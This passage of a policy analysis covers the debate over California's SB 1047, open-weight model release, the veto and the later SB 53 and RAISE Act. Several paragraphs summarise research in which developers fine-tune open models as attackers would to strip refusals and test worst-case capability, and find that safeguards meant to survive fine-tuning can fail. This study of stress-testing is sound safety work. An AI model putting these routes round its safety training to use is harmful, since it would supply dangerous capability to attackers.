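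Howard's April claim that the bill made toolmakers liable simply because someone misused their tools was therefore much weaker by the end of August, when a careful developer had a defence even after a catastrophe. But two provisions still affected open release. The bill limited the shutdown and cybersecurity duties to copies the developer controlled, but it did not similarly limit the duty to take reasonable care against harm from derivatives. It also voided any contract that shifted liability to users in exchange for access to a model, so a developer could not have used a licence to pass liability to whoever downloaded the weights.

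The bill also still barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it or a derivative "will cause or materially enable" a critical harm. The June version had said "can cause or enable". The later wording was easier to satisfy, but developers still had to judge before release what strangers would do with the model.

### Can a developer assess an open-weight model before release?

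Howard thought that no developer could make this judgement, and Mowshowitz admitted that it looked hard. Mowshowitz advised developers to assume that a malicious user would defeat any refusals a model had learned, and to test what the model could do without them, which they can at least measure. On that basis, he believed he could give reasonable assurance about every model available to the public in spring 2024.

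OpenAI used this approach in 2025 before it released gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins, Wang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the model, as an attacker might, to be as capable as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity. They let it browse the web for the biological tasks and trained it on hacking challenges for the cybersecurity ones. The fine-tuned model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had already judged to be below its "High" level of risk in both fields. In biology, it was slightly better than existing open models but not a substantial advance on them. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

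This is close to what SB 1047 would have required, and it counts against Howard's claim that developers can say nothing useful in advance. But OpenAI's staff could try only the methods they knew, in two fields, and an outsider may find better methods later, when nobody can withdraw the weights. Gpt-oss was also an easy case. Training it took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips, far too little to reach 10^26 operations, and stronger closed models already existed for comparison. The study describes no way to release a model that fails the test.

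One possible safeguard is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper, Anthony and colleagues (2025) filtered text relevant to biological weapons out of the training data, then trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of the missing material, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after training could withstand. The filtering did not measurably harm their unrelated abilities.

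In 2024 Mowshowitz warned developers not to rely on leaving a small body of data out of training, since an attacker could put it back. *Deep Ignorance* suggests he was too pessimistic about fine-tuning, because its filtered models resisted fine-tuning on 300 million tokens, 1,500 times the amount in the committee's example. But the models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt, which a search tool might provide. They were also small, and a more capable model might work out some of the information missing from its training data.

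Claims that safeguards are durable need particular care. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei, Carlini and colleagues, 2024) re-examined defences that were supposed to survive fine-tuning and found that modest changes in the test conditions could make them fail. A developer who had relied on the original tests would have been wrong in good faith. That reliance might well have counted as reasonable care under the August text, but it would not have made the published model any safer.

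Representative Zoe Lofgren, a California Democrat, objected that the testing standards the bill referred to did not yet exist. Wiener replied on 11 August in *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047* (Wiener, 2024) that the federal standards institute had just issued detailed draft guidance on misuse, and that a legislature that waited for complete clarity would never act. Research from 2025 partly vindicates him, since developers did find informative tests. On present evidence, they can make a reasonable case that a model lacks a dangerous capability, but a much weaker case that a model with such a capability is safe.

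### Would rules on deployment stop deliberate misuse?

Howard's letter proposed four alternatives to the bill. Mowshowitz dismissed three of them (support for open source, industry standards and more government expertise) because he thought they didn't address catastrophic risk. He considered the fourth, regulating applications, unworkable. He argued that once a dangerous capability is on the internet, the state has to stop people from misusing it. He asked what it could do besides punish them afterwards, which is too late for a pandemic, or monitor everybody's computers.

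By 19 June Howard had conceded that a law confined to deployment would not stop deliberate harm. Such a law works when there is an identifiable deployer with something to lose. Sun and colleagues describe a Chinese case in which a court convicted the developers of AlienChat, a chatbot application, of producing obscene material. The court blamed the developers rather than the maker of the underlying model because components they had added led the model to produce the material. Howard wanted the law to allocate blame this way, but there is no company to prosecute when somebody runs downloaded weights in private to plan an attack.

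SB 1047 would not have caught that person either. It required cloud companies to identify customers who rented enough computing to train a covered model, but the fine-tune in the example above needs less than a three-thousandth of that. The practical argument for acting before release is that it is the last point at which authorities can find a responsible party. The final bill also addressed deployment. Its safety duties applied before a developer used a model for anything beyond training, evaluation or legal compliance, so they covered the private use inside large laboratories that Howard also wanted to regulate.

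Howard and Mowshowitz both feared surveillance, but Howard expected limits on AI development to lead to it, while Mowshowitz expected it to result from letting dangerous models circulate. Howard had already named a third option in his 2023 essay, which was to protect the targets. This works better against cyberattacks than against pathogens because biological defences take longer to build, and Howard did not show that they would be ready before a model made them necessary.

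## The coalition of opponents, the veto and what followed

Howard thought changing a few definitions could make SB 1047 workable, but few of the bill's other prominent opponents agreed. The main business coalition wanted national rules instead, while the leading open-source organisations asked for amendments that would still have left developers with some duties.

### What the opponents wanted

The California Chamber of Commerce led the organised opposition. For the hearing of 18 June 2024, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) listed 19 registered opponents, mostly trade associations. Some represented technology companies, but others represented land title insurers, fuel retailers and manufacturers. The list included no AI developers or open-source groups.

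In late August, the California Chamber of Commerce told legislators in its *Floor Alert* that "no amount of fine-tuning or clarification" could fix the bill. Like Howard, the Chamber objected to regulating the technology itself and thought liability would stop developers from open-sourcing large models. It gave the example of a third party fine-tuning a model on weapons data that the original developer never used. This is a harder case for the bill's supporters than Howard's Dolphin example, because the new data could add a dangerous capability rather than change a political line. The Chamber also described liability as automatic, which was wrong by then because the amended bill judged developers by whether they had taken reasonable care.

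Andreessen Horowitz (2024), a venture capital firm with stakes in nearly 100 AI companies, made the investors' case in a letter to Wiener of 2 August. The firm argued that anyone who modified a covered model in any way would be subject to the bill. This misread the text, which treated a person as a developer only if they trained a covered model or fine-tuned one using at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm also warned that at least three existing models exceeded that number, but it was counting the computing used in those models' original training. The clause applied to the fine-tuning of models that were already covered.

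Howard predicted that developers would leave California. Wiener had said that moving would not help them, because the duties applied to anyone doing business in the state. Andreessen Horowitz replied that the bill's text contained no such condition and that courts presume a state's laws stop at its borders, so a developer could avoid the duties by leaving. It also argued that the bill violated the Constitution by burdening interstate commerce. Because of the veto, no court decided either point.

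Like Howard, the firm thought regulation should normally begin when a product is deployed. But the firm meant deployment to consumers, and complained that the bill would apply to developers who never sold their models or offered them to the public. Howard wanted the law to cover a laboratory's internal use of its own model, so on this question he was closer to Wiener than to the investors.

Andrew Ng, a machine-learning researcher who founded the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, drew nearly the same distinction as Howard. In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng (2024) compared a model to an electric motor, which can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb. He argued that if the law made motor manufacturers liable for every harmful use, they would shut down or build motors too small to be useful. He wanted regulators to judge each application and ban some if necessary. The analogy is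 weaker for the models that most worried the bill's supporters, because a model might supply expertise that an attacker lacks, while a motor adds little to a bomb-maker's abilities.

Ng acknowledged that there was no known defence against fine-tuning an open model to remove its safety training. He added that users could also trick closed models into giving harmful answers. This second point complicates Howard's argument that a company can build safeguards into a deployed system but not into a model. Safeguards on deployed systems can fail too, although operators can at least repair them.

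Mozilla, EleutherAI, and Hugging Face (2024) wrote jointly to Wiener on 8 August. Mozilla makes the Firefox browser, EleutherAI is a research group that trains open models, and Hugging Face runs the main site for sharing them. They supported the bill's aims and its plan for a public computing cluster, and they asked for four changes:

- a more exact definition of "reasonable assurance";
- a second look at duties that a developer acting in good faith might be unable to meet, especially the duty to identify tests that would cover derivatives;
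- firmer rules for the new Frontier Model Division when it updated the thresholds;
- a broader definition of open-source AI, to include models released with some legal or technical restrictions.

Two weeks later, amendments had made two of these requests moot. Legislators replaced "reasonable assurance" with "reasonable care" and, as the European Audiovisual Observatory noted, dropped the Frontier Model Division. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had pressed hardest for the August changes. The amended bill kept the duties concerning derivatives, which mattered most for open release.

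Several Democrats in Congress also opposed the bill. Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, wrote to Wiener on 7 August. According to CalChamber, the Chamber's news service, she argued that the science of AI safety was at an early stage and that the bill neglected demonstrable harms such as misinformation and discrimination. She also feared the bill would harm open source, which she credited with most of the discoveries behind modern AI, and she asked the legislature to set the bill aside for further study. In his *Response to Your Letter Regarding California Senate Bill 1047*, Wiener answered that California usually legislates on one problem at a time, and that about 30 other AI bills were still in progress. A letter from House Science Committee Democrats to the Speaker of the Assembly cites an earlier one from eight California members, including Lofgren, Anna Eshoo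 and Ro Khanna.

Academics worried about their access to models. CalChamber also reported on a *Fortune* article in which Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, warned that people would hesitate to build on open models that somebody might shut down. The June amendments had already limited the shutdown duty to copies under the developer's control. Researchers from seven University of California campuses, Stanford and the University of Southern California signed a separate statement. They called the assessment of AI capabilities unscientific and the bill's concessions to open-weight models insufficient.

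Gluck (2024) reported on the legal site Lawfare that OpenAI also opposed the bill. Its opposition is somewhat at odds with Howard's view that a law aimed at release would not harm companies that kept their weights private, and might even help them. One likely reason for it is that SB 1047 also imposed duties on those companies covering their private use of their models and their commercial services.

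### Howard's influence

The Chamber of Progress, a technology trade group, quoted Howard's April letter on its undated campaign page, *SB 1047 Pushes Tech Innovation out of CA*. The page lists him under "Issue Experts" and includes his warning that the bill could hinder the state's leadership in AI. The group chose a sentence about California's economy and left out his argument about open release. The rest of the page is less careful than Howard's letter, treating the optional limited duty exemption as a promise that every developer had to make.

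The committee's analysis of 18 June does not list Howard, fast.ai or Answer.AI among the registered supporters and opponents, although Howard had written to the bill's authors seven weeks earlier. The committee sent him its background material on the definition of artificial intelligence the day after the hearing, but legislators did not take up his main proposal, to replace "covered model" with "covered system".

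The California Chamber of Commerce had a more visible effect. Committee staff justified removing the limited duty exemption by quoting the Chamber's complaint that developers had to judge a model before training it but could not do so without training it. The Chamber's success was mixed, because removing the exemption put every covered model under the full set of duties. Staff also quoted the Chamber when they proposed narrowing the shutdown duty. Wiener told Lofgren that he had made several substantial changes in response to the open-source community but didn't name anyone.

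After the veto, Ng (2024), in *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, thanked eight people by name for helping to defeat the bill, including Li, the investor Martin Casado, Hugging Face's Clément Delangue and Meta's Yann LeCun. He did not name Howard, but said there were far too many others to list. Some of Howard's arguments resemble those of better-connected opponents. Mozilla and its partners, like Howard, compared a model to a word processor, but they did not cite him, and the comparison is obvious enough that they could have thought of it independently. None of this evidence connects Howard to a legislator's vote or to Newsom's decision.

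### The veto message

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce had urged Newsom to veto the bill, partly because small firms relied on open-source models to compete with larger ones. Earlier in September, Newsom had told a conference that the bill could have "a chilling effect on the industry", ABC News reported. He did not mention open source when he explained his veto.

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data. Howard had taken a similar position in his April letter, where he asked for rules on high-risk uses in healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. But Newsom also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions if a large system performed them. Howard's June proposal would have done the same, because it placed the bill's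 duties on every deployed system above the computing threshold, regardless of its use.

Newsom's second objection was that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public false confidence, because smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous. Howard had also argued that harm does not depend on a model's size, yet he kept the threshold in his own proposal. He used the point to argue for regulating deployed systems, while Newsom's reasoning could justify safety duties for the developers of smaller models, many of which are open-weight.

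Newsom wrote nothing about open weights, fine-tuning or a developer's liability for what others do with its model, the three subjects central to Howard's case. He called for clear and severe consequences for "bad actors", which fits Howard's wish to punish those who misuse models. But Newsom also wanted safety protocols and "proactive guardrails", and he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. He objected that SB 1047 was not based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, whereas Howard thought no evidence could make it reasonable to demand safety guarantees before a model's release.

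Howard had preferred a veto to an unamended bill, and Newsom vetoed the bill without endorsing Howard's main argument. Newsom left room for another law aimed at model developers, and he signed one a year later.

### SB 53 and later law

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts to propose a new approach. The group reported in June 2025, and Wiener turned its recommendations into SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. The Senate approved the final version 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026.

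Most of the duties the Act still places on developers concern disclosure. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) called it a "very light-touch approach" in its September analysis. A "frontier developer" is one that trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. The Act defines these as risks that could contribute, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage. Developers above the revenue threshold must also summarise their risk assessments when they make a new frontier model available. Smaller frontier developers need only publish basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and any restrictions on them.

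Howard had complained that SB 1047 never defined "deploy" or "release". SB 53 does define "deploy", but without his distinction between releasing a model and deploying it. The definition covers making a model available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, which includes publishing the weights. Legislators could treat release and deployment alike because SB 53 requires much less of developers than SB 1047 did. It has no equivalent of SB 1047's ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, so a developer may publish a frontier model's weights as long as it makes the required disclosures and, if it is a large company, follows its own framework.

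The Act partly adopts another of Howard's ideas, that the law should cover internal deployment. Large developers must now send the state's emergency services office regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from their own internal use of their models. The summaries are confidential, so outside researchers gain little of the direct access that Howard thought necessary for safety work.

Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that SB 53 adds the computing used in later modifications, such as fine-tuning, to that used in the original training. A model can therefore cross the threshold after its first training ends. But a person is a frontier developer under the Act only if they have used, or intend to use, more than 10^26 operations, so a start-up that spends $30,000 on adapting a very large open model takes on no duties. The Act also drops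 SB 1047's provisions on derivatives, including the rule that Howard had attacked with his Dolphin example. A large developer that publishes weights must still consider foreseeable misuse in its risk assessment.

The Act's penalties are also much smaller. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for a violation, whereas SB 1047 would have allowed up to $10 million for a first violation if the model's training computation had cost $100 million. The Act's penalties enforce the duties to publish, report and follow the framework, but do not make a developer pay for a catastrophe that someone else causes with its model. In its July analysis, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) noted that the new bill, unlike SB 1047, did not require developers to be able to shut a model down.

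The coalition's opposition softened but did not end. The September analysis listed Anthropic as a supporter of SB 53, and the Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group as opponents. The California Chamber of Commerce, which had called SB 1047 beyond repair, now opposed SB 53 unless legislators amended it. Some of these positions may have predated the last amendments.

New York considered a similar law, the RAISE Act. As the bill stood in autumn 2025, its liability standard required harm to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. This standard would matter for open weights because a developer could argue that a stranger's misuse was possible but not probable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act that December after negotiating changes.

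### How the forecasts fared

Howard predicted that if California restricted open models, Americans who wanted full access to a model would increasingly have to rely on China. California never imposed that restriction, but the best open-weight models are Chinese anyway. The research group Epoch AI, using its own index, found that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026.

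Howard's forecast depended on a law that never took effect, so the success of the Chinese models does not refute him. SB 1047 might have widened the gap between American and Chinese open models. But Howard already rated two Chinese models above Llama 3 in June 2024, and China's lead in late 2026 must have a cause other than the bill. That lead also supports a different part of his case, because a Californian law would have struggled to keep powerful weights out of circulation when the strongest ones came from Chinese developers.

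Newsom's objection to size thresholds had some support inside the legislature. In June 2024, the staff of the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection thought that, with better training data and model designs, a model trained with a tenth of the computing power in the bill's threshold might one day cause a critical harm. Their amendments would have let a state agency change the computing threshold starting in 2027, but not the $100 million cost threshold.

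The April version of the bill would probably have covered such a model through its clause on similar performance. That clause was part of the definition Howard called "extremely broad", and legislators removed it in June. The change made the bill more predictable for open-source developers but less able to keep up with more efficient training.

Andreessen Horowitz had called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups, noting that the computing used to train AI models was growing about fourfold a year. Mozilla and its partners also thought that start-ups and universities would soon pass the threshold. As of 2025, only a few models had reached 10^26 operations, according to the law firm Kilpatrick Townsend (2025).

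SB 53 uses the same figure of 10^26 operations to define a frontier model. The Act requires California's Department of Technology to review that definition every year and recommend any changes to the legislature, with the first report due by 1 January 2027.
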